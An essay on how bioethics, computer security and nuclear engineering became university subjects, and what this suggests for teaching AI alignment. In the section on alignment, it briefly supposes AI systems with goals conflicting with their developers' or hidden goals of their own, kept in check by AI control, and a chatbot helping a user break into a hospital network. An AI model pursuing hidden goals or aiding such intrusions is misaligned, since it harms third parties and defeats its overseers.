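# How bioethics, computer security and nuclear engineering became university subjects, and what AI alignment can learn

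## What turns a safety problem into a university subject

Bioethics, computer security and nuclear engineering now have professors, textbooks and degrees, but none of them existed as a subject in 1940. Each developed around a danger: doctors who ran unethical experiments on patients, shared computers that could leak military secrets, and reactors whose radiation could kill the people running them. AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, also began with a danger. Universities have taught it for roughly ten years, at first under other names. The history of the older subjects shows how concern about a danger leads to university courses, and who designs those courses before the subject has any experts.

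"Security" here means computer security, the protection of computers and data from attack or misuse. It does not include national security or the guarding of power stations.

### Disciplines, occupations and professions

People can work on a danger for years before any university teaches it. In *Implanting a Discipline*, a history of nuclear engineering in the United States, Britain and Canada, Johnston (2009) follows the sociologist Andrew Abbott in distinguishing occupations, professions and disciplines. An *occupation* is the work itself, such as running the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, Washington, in the 1940s. A *profession* is the organised community of workers and the status others grant it. American nuclear specialists took a step towards one when they formed the American Nuclear Society in 1954. A *discipline* is a body of knowledge with its own courses, teachers, texts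 and recognised standing in universities. American nuclear engineering became one only in the 1960s, some twenty years after the first reactors ran.

A *canon* is the set of texts, methods and problems that teachers expect a newcomer to learn. When Iowa State University advertised for nuclear engineering staff in 1960, it asked for a working knowledge of "reactor analysis at the Glasstone and Edlund level", meaning the level of a single 1952 textbook.

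*Jurisdiction*, an idea from Abbott that is widely used in studies of medicine, is a group's accepted authority to define and handle a class of problems. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, explains that occupations claim jurisdiction before the public, the law and other professions, usually by citing specialised knowledge that lets them classify a problem, reason about it and act on it. A group can also win jurisdiction by defining a familiar problem in new terms that place it inside the group's own domain. *A Disputed Hegemony*, a study of Dutch neurosurgery, gives Abbott's name for this move, "abstraction". American doctors had jurisdiction over medical ethics until the 1960s, then lost much of it to philosophers, theologians and lawyers, who redescribed hard cases, which doctors had seen as questions of good practice, as questions of moral principle.

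*Accreditation* is formal approval of a course or institution against published criteria. In 1988, for example, the commission that accredits American hospitals began requiring each hospital to have an ethics committee or an equivalent. *Certification* is formal approval of an individual's competence, usually by examination. Some bioethicists want certification for the consultants who advise hospitals on difficult cases, but the sociologist Charles Bosk has objected.

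### Three short chronologies

Bioethics took shape quickly. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described 22 cases of unethical experiments on people, and in the same decade kidney dialysis and organ transplants raised moral questions that many doctors felt unable to answer alone. Stevens (2014), in *The History of Bioethics*, dates the first two research institutes, the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, to 1969 and 1971, and the first federal bioethics commission to 1974. The Belmont Report, which set guidelines for human experiments, followed in 1978, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with its four principles, in 1979. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, quotes the historian Robert Baker on two surveys of American medical schools. In 1972 none of the 94 schools that replied required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent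 of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics by 1984.

The dates fit the usual account, in which scandals created bioethics, less well than one would expect. Muehlhauser names the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers left many Black men untreated, among the scandals that started the field in the 1960s. But Stevens points out that the public learned of Tuskegee in 1972, when both institutes were already open. Stevens asks whether historians have mistaken sequence for cause, and traces the earliest calls for outside moral advice to doctors and scientists themselves.

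In computer security the military came first, with the US Air Force paying in the early 1970s for research into how one shared computer could hold files at different levels of secrecy without leaking them. According to *Ph.D.s in Cybersecurity*, a history by Purdue University's security research centre, CERIAS, Dorothy Denning completed a doctorate on secure information flow at Purdue in 1975 and began a regular course there in data security in 1981. Organised academic work picked up after November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the internet. Growth was still slow, and in 1997 the Purdue professor Eugene Spafford told Congress that the country had only four major academic programmes in the field. The National Security Agency began designating universities as Centers of Academic Excellence (CAE) in 1999, and in 2000 Purdue opened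 what it describes as the first graduate degree in the subject anywhere.

Nuclear engineering started inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and secrecy kept it in government laboratories for a decade. Until the mid-1950s, Johnston found, the field had no open scientific meetings, courses or journals and very few books, and newcomers learned it at laboratory schools, especially at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it possible for the field to move into ordinary universities. In 1960 the American Nuclear Society and the American Society for Engineering Education set out what a nuclear engineer should learn, and by the mid-1960s nuclear engineering was an established academic subject.

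Nuclear engineering and computer security each took about twenty years to get from the first regular teaching to that kind of place. Bioethics was faster, at least in medical schools. The end points are partly subjective, but these times give a rough scale for judging AI alignment, which has been taught for only ten years.

### Alignment and AI safety

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and the research on that problem. *AI safety* is the wider field concerned with preventing harm from AI, and it includes alignment, misuse, security and governance. A chatbot can be aligned with its user and still endanger other people, for example by helping that user break into a hospital's network. Conversely, a system whose goals conflict with its developers' might do no damage as long as they watch and restrict it closely. Safety research on AI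 control aims to prevent harm in this way.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates the terms in much the same way. It defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even successfully aligned systems do not necessarily make society safe, because safety also depends on how AI systems, people and institutions affect one another.

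Specialists have not agreed on any of these definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats alignment as the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, while the International AI Safety Report treats it as a property of a system. According to a note to the Singapore glossary, authors use definitions that are not equivalent. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a more basic disagreement, in which researchers often differ over what kind of thing they are trying to align as well as the standard it should meet. On one common reading, an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, so aligning a system means making it better at carrying out tasks. A teacher who accepts that reading could build a course almost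 entirely from ordinary machine learning, but one who worries about capable systems with hidden goals of their own would need quite different material.

The boundaries of AI safety are also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They observe that in practice its members often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal, and reserve the name "AI safety" for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue that this dispute has practical consequences, because a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and which people governments consult as experts.

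Harding and Kirk-Giannini call AI safety a discipline, but they use the word for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers and invite readers with a stricter definition to say "field" instead. If a discipline must have courses, teachers, texts and standing in universities, alignment is partway to becoming one.

AI safety has a short history as a university subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that very capable AI could threaten human existence, and credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning that worry into a technical agenda of five problems. University teaching followed within months. In autumn 2016 the University of Washington's *The Artificial Intelligence Seminar (CSE590a)* (2016) covered AI safety alongside explainable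 AI and ethics, and its members read *Concrete Problems* in October. It may not have been the first such class. In spring 2018 Columbia University taught a full course, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018), which began with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and went on to liability, unemployment and autonomous weapons. Stanford University ran a seminar on AI safety, *CS 521*, the same spring.

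Courses devoted to alignment came later. *About This Course*, the syllabus of a graduate course from early 2024, divided the topics into those with a good published literature, such as robustness, and those that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers. The teacher planned to lecture on the second group and warned that most of it had never appeared in a course like this. Harvard offered a graduate course on alignment and safety, *CS 2881R*, in autumn 2025. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, its head teaching assistant urged other universities to copy the course and shared materials to help them.

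### Four working parts

Johnston writes that American universities taking up nuclear engineering in the late 1950s were held back because they had too few qualified teachers, no suitable textbooks or curricula, and no authoritative body to define the subject and approve standards. Money was plentiful because the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear work, was spending heavily on education.

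That inventory also applies to other subjects. Someone has to define the subject and train its first teachers, who will have studied something else. Someone has to pay for it before there are enough students to justify the cost. Certain texts and methods become standard, sometimes because they are the best and sometimes because they are the only ones in print when the courses start. Accreditors may then write the result into rules. The four parts also affect one another, so an early choice in one can spread to the others and persist after better options appear. This is called lock-in.

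### Why these three fields, and what they cannot show

Each of the three fields resembles alignment in a different way. Bioethicists were mostly outsiders who claimed authority over the conduct of a powerful profession. Computer security grew up largely within computer science departments, where much alignment teaching now happens, and it too deals with systems that behave well until someone finds a flaw. In nuclear engineering, the people who understood the technology worked in a few closed institutions, and universities had to hire them or learn from them. Similarly, a few companies now hold much of the practical knowledge about the most capable AI systems.

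Choosing cases for their resemblance can bias the conclusions. Muehlhauser also chose cases this way, for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted lessons for its own funding of AI risk research. The main criteria were similarity to that research as it stood in mid-2016 and the availability of good sources. Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, often work. But fields that grew leave better sources than fields that died, so a sample chosen this way will tend to make the funders' methods look more effective than they were.

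Any comparison of bioethics, computer security and nuclear engineering has the same survivorship problem, because all three fields lasted. All three had government money, early centres of training or research, and a danger that the public could grasp. These may be the reasons they lasted, but they may also be just as common among forgotten fields, and we can't tell which by looking only at survivors. Muehlhauser did look at two stunted fields, cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of later revival) and molecular nanotechnology (the proposal to build machines atom by atom). Advocates of both courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thinks this plausibly held both fields back. This is a useful warning, but two cases are too few, and these two too unusual, to serve as a control group for the three fields that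 lasted.

Three cases also cannot separate causes that arrived together. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for university equipment, supported new textbooks, helped to train faculty and turned to the engineering educators who went on to draft the 1960 criteria. If American nuclear courses came to look alike, the money, the books, the teachers or the criteria could be the reason. Nuclear engineering is also an unusual case. Johnston considers it unique in having been built by the state, from the outside in. The bioethics record has a different weakness. Stevens notes that most accounts of the field's birth come from bioethicists or from social scientists who worked among them.

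Comparisons between countries within a single field give somewhat better evidence. Britain built reactors and faced the same hazards as the United States, yet nuclear engineering did not become a separate discipline there in the same period. Christopher Hinton, who ran the industrial side of the British programme, regarded nuclear power as an extension of existing engineering and pressed universities to teach it that way. Baker argues that European medical societies never gave up their authority over ethics, and that bioethicists there remained second-tier figures. Countries differ in many ways at once, so neither comparison isolates a single cause. Still, the technology and the danger were much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, while the people with the authority to define the subject differed.

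## Who defined the new subjects and trained their first teachers

### Why American doctors lost medical ethics

Baker argues that American doctors lost control of medical ethics, while European doctors kept it, because the American Medical Association (AMA) had stopped using its authority decades before any rival appeared. Muehlhauser quotes this explanation at length and finds it compelling.

From 1903 until the 1970s, Baker writes, the AMA left ethics to each doctor's conscience. Its *Principles of Medical Ethics* were standards "by which a physician may determine the propriety of his conduct", so nobody could give the profession's view of a hard case. From the 1960s, research scandals and new treatments forced legislators, officials and judges to make moral decisions about medicine, and they wanted advice. The AMA, which was also busy opposing Medicare, Medicaid and the racial integration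 of medicine, had little to offer, so they turned to what Baker calls "a hodgepodge of ex-theologians, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists" and others. These people became the experts largely because they were available.

Baker's best evidence comes from Europe. Kidney machines and transplants were just as disruptive there, but European medical societies kept taking positions and negotiating with governments. The Royal Dutch Medical Association settled the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities and gave bioethicists no major part in the decision. In Britain, the National Health Service rationed dialysis by quietly reserving it for younger patients, and no bioethicists protested. This case also shows a drawback of medical control of ethics, because elderly people went without treatment under a rule that nobody had debated in public.

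Bioethicists soon had a place in American hospitals too. A 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals, all with over 200 beds, found ethics committees in only 4.3 percent of them. The AMA had opposed such committees. A presidential commission published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985, according to Baker, 60 percent of hospitals had one. The rise is so steep that the two surveys may not have covered the same kinds of hospital. Committee members had to learn how to discuss ethics, and bioethicists were ready to teach them. Within three years of opening with foundation money, the Kennedy Institute alone had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

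By contrast, Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist who published a history of the field in 1998, describes scientists at conferences in the early 1960s confessing their worries about the problems that the new medicine and biology were raising. Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center, likewise attributes the rise of bioethics to public scrutiny of medicine and to the moral problems that new technology was creating. On this view, the outsiders came because the questions were new and the scientists wanted help. Stevens's finding that doctors and scientists were the first to call for outside advice supports this view.

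Baker's account better explains why bioethics began in America, and new technology better explains why it began in the 1960s. The vacuum Baker describes had existed for some sixty years before anyone filled it, while the same technology also reached Europe, where doctors kept control. The accounts conflict over whether doctors abandoned the subject or invited others in, and there is evidence of both. According to Jonsen, the doctors and scientists who testified at Senator Walter Mondale's early hearings on bioethics tended to play down the need for more ethical analysis and expressed concern about outsiders. They seem to have wanted to keep their authority, but organised medicine had not done the work that would have justified it, which is closer to Baker's view. Muehlhauser also favours that view, but warns that the summary rests on reading or skimming a few histories and might be substantially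 wrong.

### Whether reactors needed a new kind of engineer

Nuclear engineering had no such owner to displace, because governments had created the work and employed nearly everyone who did it. People disagreed instead about whether it was a new subject at all. A power reactor makes heat to drive a turbine, and engineers had understood turbines for generations. But reactors also posed new problems. Radiation changes the strength of a reactor's metal parts, and nobody can enter the core to repair them. At Hanford, an unexpected by-product of the chain reaction almost stopped the first big reactor from working. Johnston traces the American and British answers largely to two men.

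Walter Zinn, a physicist who had helped design the wartime reactors, became the first director of Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. He focused Argonne on designing and building reactors and on basic research, and it filled with people who had learned the work during the war. American institutions adopted the title "nuclear engineer" with little argument, though its meaning was still unclear. Employees of Argonne, Oak Ridge and the government's industrial contractors dominated the American Nuclear Society. The Atomic Energy Commission supported university teaching, and in 1960 the Society and the engineering educators declared in a report that the subject was a separate branch of engineering.

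Christopher Hinton had been an engineer at the chemical company ICI and had managed chemical factories during the war. That background encouraged Hinton to organise Britain's industrial reactors along ICI's lines and to treat nuclear power as an extension of existing engineering. The civil service already classified its engineers as chemical, civil, electrical or mechanical, and saw no reason to add another category. J. V. Dunworth, who headed the reactor division of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected without success that reactors were orders of magnitude more complex than ordinary power stations.

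The older professions had their own reasons to side with Hinton. In 1955 the institutions of civil, mechanical, electrical and chemical engineers joined with the Institute of Physics to form the British Nuclear Energy Conference, with Hinton as first chairman. When a separate Institution of Nuclear Engineers appeared a few years later, the civil and chemical engineers replied that the industry had produced a new challenge for existing engineers, not a new kind of engineer. The new institution never gained the standing of the older bodies.

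Hinton applied the same view to university teaching. When Queen Mary College in London wanted a recommendation for a chair of nuclear engineering, he suggested choosing a conventional academic engineer and sending him for six months to Harwell, the main British atomic research laboratory. John Kay, a former subordinate of Hinton's, became a professor at Imperial College and in 1957 proposed a postgraduate course for people who already had a degree in one of the recognised branches. Imperial started teaching the next year, with "nuclear power" in the mechanical engineering department and "nuclear technology" in chemical engineering. Birmingham placed a one-year master's course in its physics department. Students at these universities could learn a good deal about reactors, but almost always as an addition to another subject.

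The Canadian case helps show how much Hinton's opinion can explain. Johnston (2009), in *Creating a Canadian Profession*, describes a programme that avoided weapons work and grew out of the National Research Council, where scientists and engineers were used to working together. Canadians accepted the title "nuclear engineer" as readily as Americans did. Yet their profession formed later than either the American or the British one, and the university subject stayed small because there were few students and few places for them to work. Believing that reactors were new was clearly not enough to make the subject grow. American universities also had a large industry to supply and a federal agency eager to fund them. Hinton's opinion probably explains the form of British teaching better than it explains why there was so little of it.

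### Schools inside the laboratories

While reactor design was secret, the laboratories had to do the teaching. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who had led the wartime reactor designers in Chicago, opened the Clinton Training School at Oak Ridge in 1946. About 50 people from industry, universities and the armed forces attended, including Hyman Rickover, who later championed the nuclear navy. The school closed in 1947, when the company running the site left. Fourteen south-eastern universities then formed the Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies, which taught the least secret parts of the field, such as radiation protection and the medical use of isotopes, to about 70 people a year.

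Reactor design needed tighter control, so the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology (ORSORT), which opened in 1950, admitted only vetted US citizens until 1960. What it could teach them depended on how quickly information was declassified. Its teachers included half a dozen physicists from Wigner's Chicago group. The 46 students in the first year came from the Atomic Energy Commission and military contractors, and the government sponsored all of them. In 1951 most students came from companies building reactors for the Navy, and the following class had 81 members. Most students already held a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

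Britain copied the arrangement. Harwell began a four-week school on isotopes in 1951 and added a 12-week Reactor School in 1955. Its 150-hour course covered topics from reactor theory and heat stresses to extracting new fuel from old. At first only British subjects could attend. In August 1955 a United Nations conference in Geneva made so much reactor technology public that Harwell could teach the course openly and take foreign students. The Ministry of Education wanted technical colleges to take over the introductory six weeks, and judged that three college courses would be enough for all of England.

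American ambitions were larger, and in 1955 Argonne brought together eight universities to plan advanced teaching. Andrew Longacre, who represented the University of Illinois, warned that the technology's pioneers had come from many backgrounds and learned on the job, and that textbooks and professional societies had not produced even a tacit agreement on what counted as adequate preparation. He added that government laboratories and contractors had hired nearly everyone with any training, so a university would have to wait or "cope with an inferior staff". The committee accepted that these problems were real but went ahead. Each university would teach a core programme with government help, while Argonne would train teachers and give graduate students the last part of their training.

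Longacre was right about the staff. When the University of Arizona began its programme in 1959, Lynn Weaver, who ran it, had two degrees in electrical engineering and some experience of reactor control from a project to build a nuclear-powered bomber. Weaver had taken one course from an ORSORT graduate and learned the rest from the few books in print. Most of the half-dozen other teachers had worked for one company, General Atomics. The University of Cincinnati, advertising the same year, was willing to take an experimental physicist, an electrical engineer or a PhD from any other branch of engineering, and called reactor experience desirable but not necessary.

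The textbooks were not much help. A professor at Wayne State University complained in 1959 that nuclear scientists had written most of them, and that the books had badly ordered topics, poor exercises and inconsistent data. The field had few standard methods of analysis or design to put in a textbook, and even its so-called fundamental constants might change from day to day.

Many of the first university teachers therefore learned the subject either from a small group that had designed reactors together in Chicago or from people that group had taught. The Atomic Energy Commission and the universities trained more teachers in summer courses of one or two months. In 1957, ORSORT joined with several universities to offer a two-year curriculum. It closed in 1965, after fifteen years, once university programmes could run without it.

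### What secrecy did to the profession

Secrecy delayed this handover and affected who entered the field and how they saw themselves. Johnston (2011), in *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists*, compares the American, British and Canadian programmes and finds similar effects in all three. The first journals with real detail on atomic energy went only to approved readers. The first American textbook on reactor theory, published in 1950, was 71 pages long and drew on declassified lecture notes. According to its foreword, most of the work was still secret and would probably stay so for some time.

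Experienced engineers also had trouble. In 1950 the US government asked Du Pont, which had built the wartime reactors at Hanford, to design new ones at Savannah River in South Carolina. Du Pont's managers found that the knowledge of the previous five years was classified or scattered among restricted laboratories. One complained that the Atomic Energy Commission had no courses for reactor physicists and no coherent teaching material. In another case, an academic at the University of Chicago hesitated to take a post at McMaster University in Ontario because a colleague had warned that teaching there could lead to a conviction for revealing atomic secrets.

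Nuclear specialists had difficulty forming a profession because they could not meet or publish openly. Their only employer, the government, also checked their politics. From 1950 Argonne required an FBI investigation of new staff, and an anonymous report could start another later. People under suspicion could not always learn the charges against them. In Britain the Atomic Scientists' Association tried to speak for scientists and engineers in public, but it disbanded in 1959 after ministers attacked its report on nuclear fallout and its officers found their position untenable. Open societies and journals arrived only after Eisenhower's 1953 speech. The American Nuclear Society immediately began holding open conferences and publishing a journal that anyone could read. Even so, Johnston argues, nuclear engineers largely continued to let governments and employers speak for them, and the industry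 remained reluctant to discuss costs and safety.

Secrecy did the subject some good, because it put physicists, chemists and engineers in the same closed buildings with plenty of money. Some of them enjoyed it. Alvin Weinberg, later director of Oak Ridge, remembered the wartime designers as "children in a toy factory". At the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, the head of engineering thought the work had required a completely new branch of engineering. Knowledge grew quickly in such places but spread poorly between them. Someone at Chalk River, the Canadian laboratory, complained in a memo that about 40 men were having to repeat what several thousand Americans had already done.

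It is hard to say how much secrecy affected whether nuclear engineering became a discipline. All three countries had it, so it cannot explain why the discipline formed in America but not in Britain. No country with a large reactor programme ran it openly in those years, so there is no open programme for comparison. It is safer to conclude that secrecy left a few laboratories in charge of the first syllabus.

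### A handful of security laboratories

Academic computer security had a milder version of the same problem. It had a home in computer science departments, but few people there took it up. According to Spafford's 1997 paper *One View of A Critical National Need*, most students learned about security, if at all, from a short chapter in an operating systems textbook, and their lecturer usually had no experience in the subject to add to it. The few dedicated textbooks in common use were mostly about cryptography or out of date. Spafford wrote that even specialists disagreed on exactly what the field included.

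The four major programmes Spafford counted were research centres at George Mason, the University of California at Davis, Purdue, and Wisconsin–Milwaukee, which announced its centre only in November 1996. Purdue's COAST Laboratory, which Spafford had started in 1992, had almost a dozen faculty members and more than 35 students. Witness introductions in *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997), a transcript from the Federation of American Scientists, describe COAST as the largest academic group of its kind in the world.

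Over five years the four centres together had produced 16 PhDs in security, while universities in the United States and Canada awarded roughly 5,500 in computer science and engineering. Spafford acknowledged that other universities had produced some security graduates too. It mattered more for the subject's growth that only three of the 16 took academic jobs, which left few new teachers for the next group of students. Companies offered new COAST PhDs almost $100,000, while an assistant professor could expect about $67,900 for a full year. Graduates also believed that journals and tenure committees favoured abstract theory over experimental work.

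Four years later the shortage had barely eased. Spafford told Congress in 2001 that 23 universities, some of the best-known in the field, had graduated 20 security PhDs in three years (*Statement of Eugene H. Spafford*). These universities typically had three or four computer science faculty working on security, many of whom spent much of their time teaching basic computing courses. The numbers later rose a great deal, although the counts are not entirely consistent.

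| Period | Security PhDs a year | Who counted, and what |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to 1997 | about 3 | Spafford, at four centres |
| Three years to 2001 | fewer than 7 | Spafford, at 23 universities |
| 1988–1998 | 5–10 | CERIAS, national estimate |
| 1999–2010 | 30–50 | CERIAS, national estimate |
| 2011 onwards | 100–150 or more | CERIAS, national estimate |

The national estimates call for some caution because Rob Morton, a former doctoral student of Spafford's, compiled them with the help of Google Gemini's search tool, and CERIAS, the centre that grew out of COAST, corrected only the Purdue figures from local records. CERIAS published the estimates in December 2025. Internet News' *Experts See Shortfall in Cybersecurity Research* reports another estimate by Spafford, of 50 to 60 a year in fields related to computer security, which is between the figures in the last two rows.

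Purdue's own total may also be too high. CERIAS credits the university with 400 to 500 PhDs mainly on security, privacy or cryptography between 1988 and 2024, but the centre's roster, *352 PhD Graduates since 1994*, includes theses on puns, breast cancer cells and the shaping of laser pulses. The roster also omits some security graduates who never joined the centre, so it errs in both directions. It agrees well with Spafford's bleak picture of the early years, listing five graduates up to 1998, one of whom wrote about scheduling. A rise from a handful of graduates a year to a hundred or more is believable, but the exact figures are unreliable.

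Because there were so few graduates, the early centres strongly influenced who taught the subject elsewhere. Matt Bishop was the teaching assistant for Dorothy Denning's security course at Purdue, finished a PhD under Denning in 1984, and later led a research group at Davis. According to CERIAS, Davis graduates then filled many of the first security posts at other universities. CERIAS also credits Spafford's testimony with inspiring federal scholarships and the NSA's Centers of Academic Excellence. In a 2019 CERIAS post, however, Spafford recalls being the first to call for such schemes in public but shares the credit with others, especially the White House security official Richard Clarke.

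### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had committed advocates, some private money and plenty of publicity, but neither won a secure place in universities. Companies froze only about 250 people in the half-century after cryonics began in the 1960s. Eric Drexler promoted molecular nanotechnology and its proposed building machines, called assemblers, from the mid-1980s. The US government largely excluded him when it set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in the early 2000s. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science.

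Muehlhauser suggests that the early publicity and the disparagement of neighbouring fields made enemies of the scientists both groups most needed. These were cryobiologists (who study living tissue at low temperatures) and chemists, the natural source of recruits and research grants. The press attention irritated them, and some wrongly suspected that it was bringing the groups large sums of money.

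The established scientists responded with boundary work, which means efforts by members of a field to keep other people or topics out. According to Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. He says they also changed their society's bylaws to block new cryonicist members, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and asked California's funeral regulator to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down. Darwin is a cryonicist, and Muehlhauser notes that his account may be biased.

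Muehlhauser first raises a simpler explanation, that the fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Nobody had revived a frozen person or built an assembler, and scientists might have stayed away even if the advocates had been polite. The scientists' hostility fits both explanations, because those who thought the claims were false would have resented the publicity for that reason too. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether the quarrels made much difference.

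The history of bioethics suggests that quarrels with established professions were not decisive. Bioethicists annoyed many doctors but still took over much of medical ethics, because courts and commissions had cases to decide and the AMA had not given them advice. Courts had no similar need for advice on reviving the dead. The government did want a new field of nanotechnology, but it could choose chemists and materials scientists, whose work was more feasible than Drexler's. This favours the simpler explanation, although Drexler's long quarrel with the chemists probably hurt his chances.

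## Who paid for the new subjects, and what the money changed

All three subjects had patrons. Private foundations paid for much of early bioethics, and a single federal agency paid for most of the early teaching of nuclear engineering. Defence and science agencies funded computer security, partly because the government wanted to hire the graduates. But money alone does not create a discipline, since donors kept cryonics and molecular nanotechnology going for decades without getting either into universities.

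### What the foundations bought in bioethics

Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks they probably played a major role in revolutionising medical ethics. He made the estimate while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with an interest in finding that grants work, but he is frank about his doubts. He gathered candidate fields from the organisation's earlier work, an almanac of American philanthropy and colleagues' suggestions, and chose among them partly for their similarity to AI risk research. Bioethics is the only field he describes that he examined fairly thoroughly.

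Most of the money went to two centres. One of them, the Hastings Center, received money from the Rockefeller Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities (a federal agency) and two individuals, John D. Rockefeller III and Elizabeth Dollard. Its founders had expected a staff of four or five at most, but it quickly outgrew that. It hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal.

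The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute, which built a research library, edited an encyclopedia and made television programmes. The foundation also supported a medical ethics programme at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and the first full programme at a medical school, at the University of Wisconsin, in 1973. Its money probably mattered most because it gave a few people time to write. Early members of the Kennedy Institute wrote the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which teachers elsewhere then used.

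The Society for Health and Human Values, which grew out of a committee of Methodists and Presbyterians, received substantial money from the Russell Sage Foundation but never became as influential as the two centres.

The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, whom Muehlhauser quotes, think it highly likely that bioethics would have been "stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser's impression is that it would have grown much more slowly, though he says it is hard to know. He thinks the funders did the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much followed. If Baker is right about the vacuum in American medical ethics, the demand for advice already existed, and somebody would probably have met it eventually. On that reading, the grants mainly affected who met it first and what they had already written.

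Muehlhauser found a similar pattern in law and economics, a field that uses economics to analyse legal rules. The Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations gave it at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989. After Chicago, Yale and Harvard adopted it, other law schools felt they had to follow, and eight more opened Olin-funded programmes or centres in four years. A related fellowship scheme paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows took academic jobs. By contrast, only three of the 16 computer security PhDs that Spafford counted in 1997 had gone into academia.

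### What the Atomic Energy Commission bought

The Atomic Energy Commission spread its money much more widely. Russell Poor, its director of nuclear education, wrote in *The Atomic Energy Commission and Nuclear Education* (1963) that its first big educational effort outside its own laboratories was a national fellowship programme for doctoral students and recent PhDs. He added that most of its education programmes were for graduates.

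The Commission also paid for equipment. Physics Today's *Aid to Education* (1961) reported that by February 1961 it had given $18.4 million to 330 institutions in four years, an average of about $56,000 each. It had also lent many of them nuclear materials, worth about $10 million in all. By August the grants had passed $20 million, according to Physics Today's *Equipment* (1961). Some of the money went to biology and medicine, but engineering departments also used it to buy small reactors for teaching.

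Money on this scale created pressure to start courses. According to Johnston, the Wayne State professor who disliked the available textbooks felt "an obligation" to teach the subject because the Commission had set aside "hundreds of millions of dollars" for it. The equipment grants came to only a small part of that, so he must have been counting much more than the grants or exaggerating. The federal money was one of his reasons for planning a course in a subject he thought was changing too fast to teach well.

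Most American programmes in nuclear engineering therefore began between 1955 and 1965, and their reactors date from the same period. This caused trouble later, because the reactors' operating licences lasted 30 or 40 years and many universities had to renew them at around the same time. The government had helped to buy the equipment, but the universities paid most of the running costs. In 2000 they were spending over $25 million a year to operate about 30 reactors, while the Department of Energy, by then the main federal funder, contributed $4.3 million for fuel, instruments and shared use.

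### How nuclear engineering shrank

Those figures come from a panel that advised the Department in May 2000. *The Future of University Nuclear Engineering Programs*, by Corradini, Adams and colleagues, found that the numbers of independent programmes and working university reactors had both fallen by about half since the mid-1980s. Undergraduate enrolment had begun to fall earlier, from 2,095 in 1977 to 1,001 in 1991, according to Twombly's *Undergraduate Enrollment Drop Threatens Nuclear Science*.

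Other counts of the programmes differ, though both show a severe loss. *The Use of Undergraduate Minors to Meet National Needs* (Corradini, Duderstadt and Martin, 2003) reported that the number of programmes fell from 80 to 40 in a decade, and that enrolment fell from 3,440 to 1,520. *Nuclear engineering, going forward* (Caracappa, 2010) reported that there had never been more than 50 programmes and that about 30 were left. The larger figures may include nuclear options inside other departments.

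The main cause of the decline was probably that American utilities had ordered no new nuclear power stations for almost three decades. Students in the 2003 study's focus groups thought of nuclear engineering as a declining field with few jobs, and were surprised to hear that employers were short of graduates. The panel also described a cycle in which falling enrolment led universities to close programmes, which reduced enrolment further. Deans hesitated to approve new posts, and by 2000 more than two thirds of the teachers were 45 or older.

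Dependence on one funder made this worse. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and other funders of basic science generally regarded nuclear engineering as the Energy Department's responsibility. The Department's fellowship programme had shrunk to $0.8 million a year, enough for fewer than five new doctoral students nationwide. Corradini and colleagues asked the Department to return to the old Commission's model and spend $5 million a year, which would pay for 20 new doctoral fellowships and 40 master's scholarships annually.

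Meanwhile, departments broadened their subject to survive. According to Caracappa, many began to define nuclear engineering as any use of nuclear and atomic interactions, which let them teach medical imaging, plasma physics and homeland security. The panel worried that this would dilute what undergraduates learned about fission reactors.

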